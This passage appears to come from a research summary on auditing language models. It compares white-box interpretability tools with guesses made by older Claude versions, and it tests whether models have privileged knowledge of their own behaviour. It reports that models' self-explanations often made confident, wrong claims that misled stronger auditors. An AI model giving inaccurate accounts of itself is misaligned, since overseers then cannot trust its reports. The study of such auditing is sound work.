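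Supporters of white-box tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to confirm. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, without the cause, to two older versions of Claude. In every case, both versions named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The tool's suggestions were therefore not hard to guess once somebody had noticed the behaviour. A tool that scans thousands of conversations for odd activations might still help people notice such behaviour in the first place.

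The study also tested how far an auditor can rely on a model's account of itself. After training on the study's experimental results, models became much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This is evidence against the idea that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour, at least after this kind of training. The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weaker AI systems predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.
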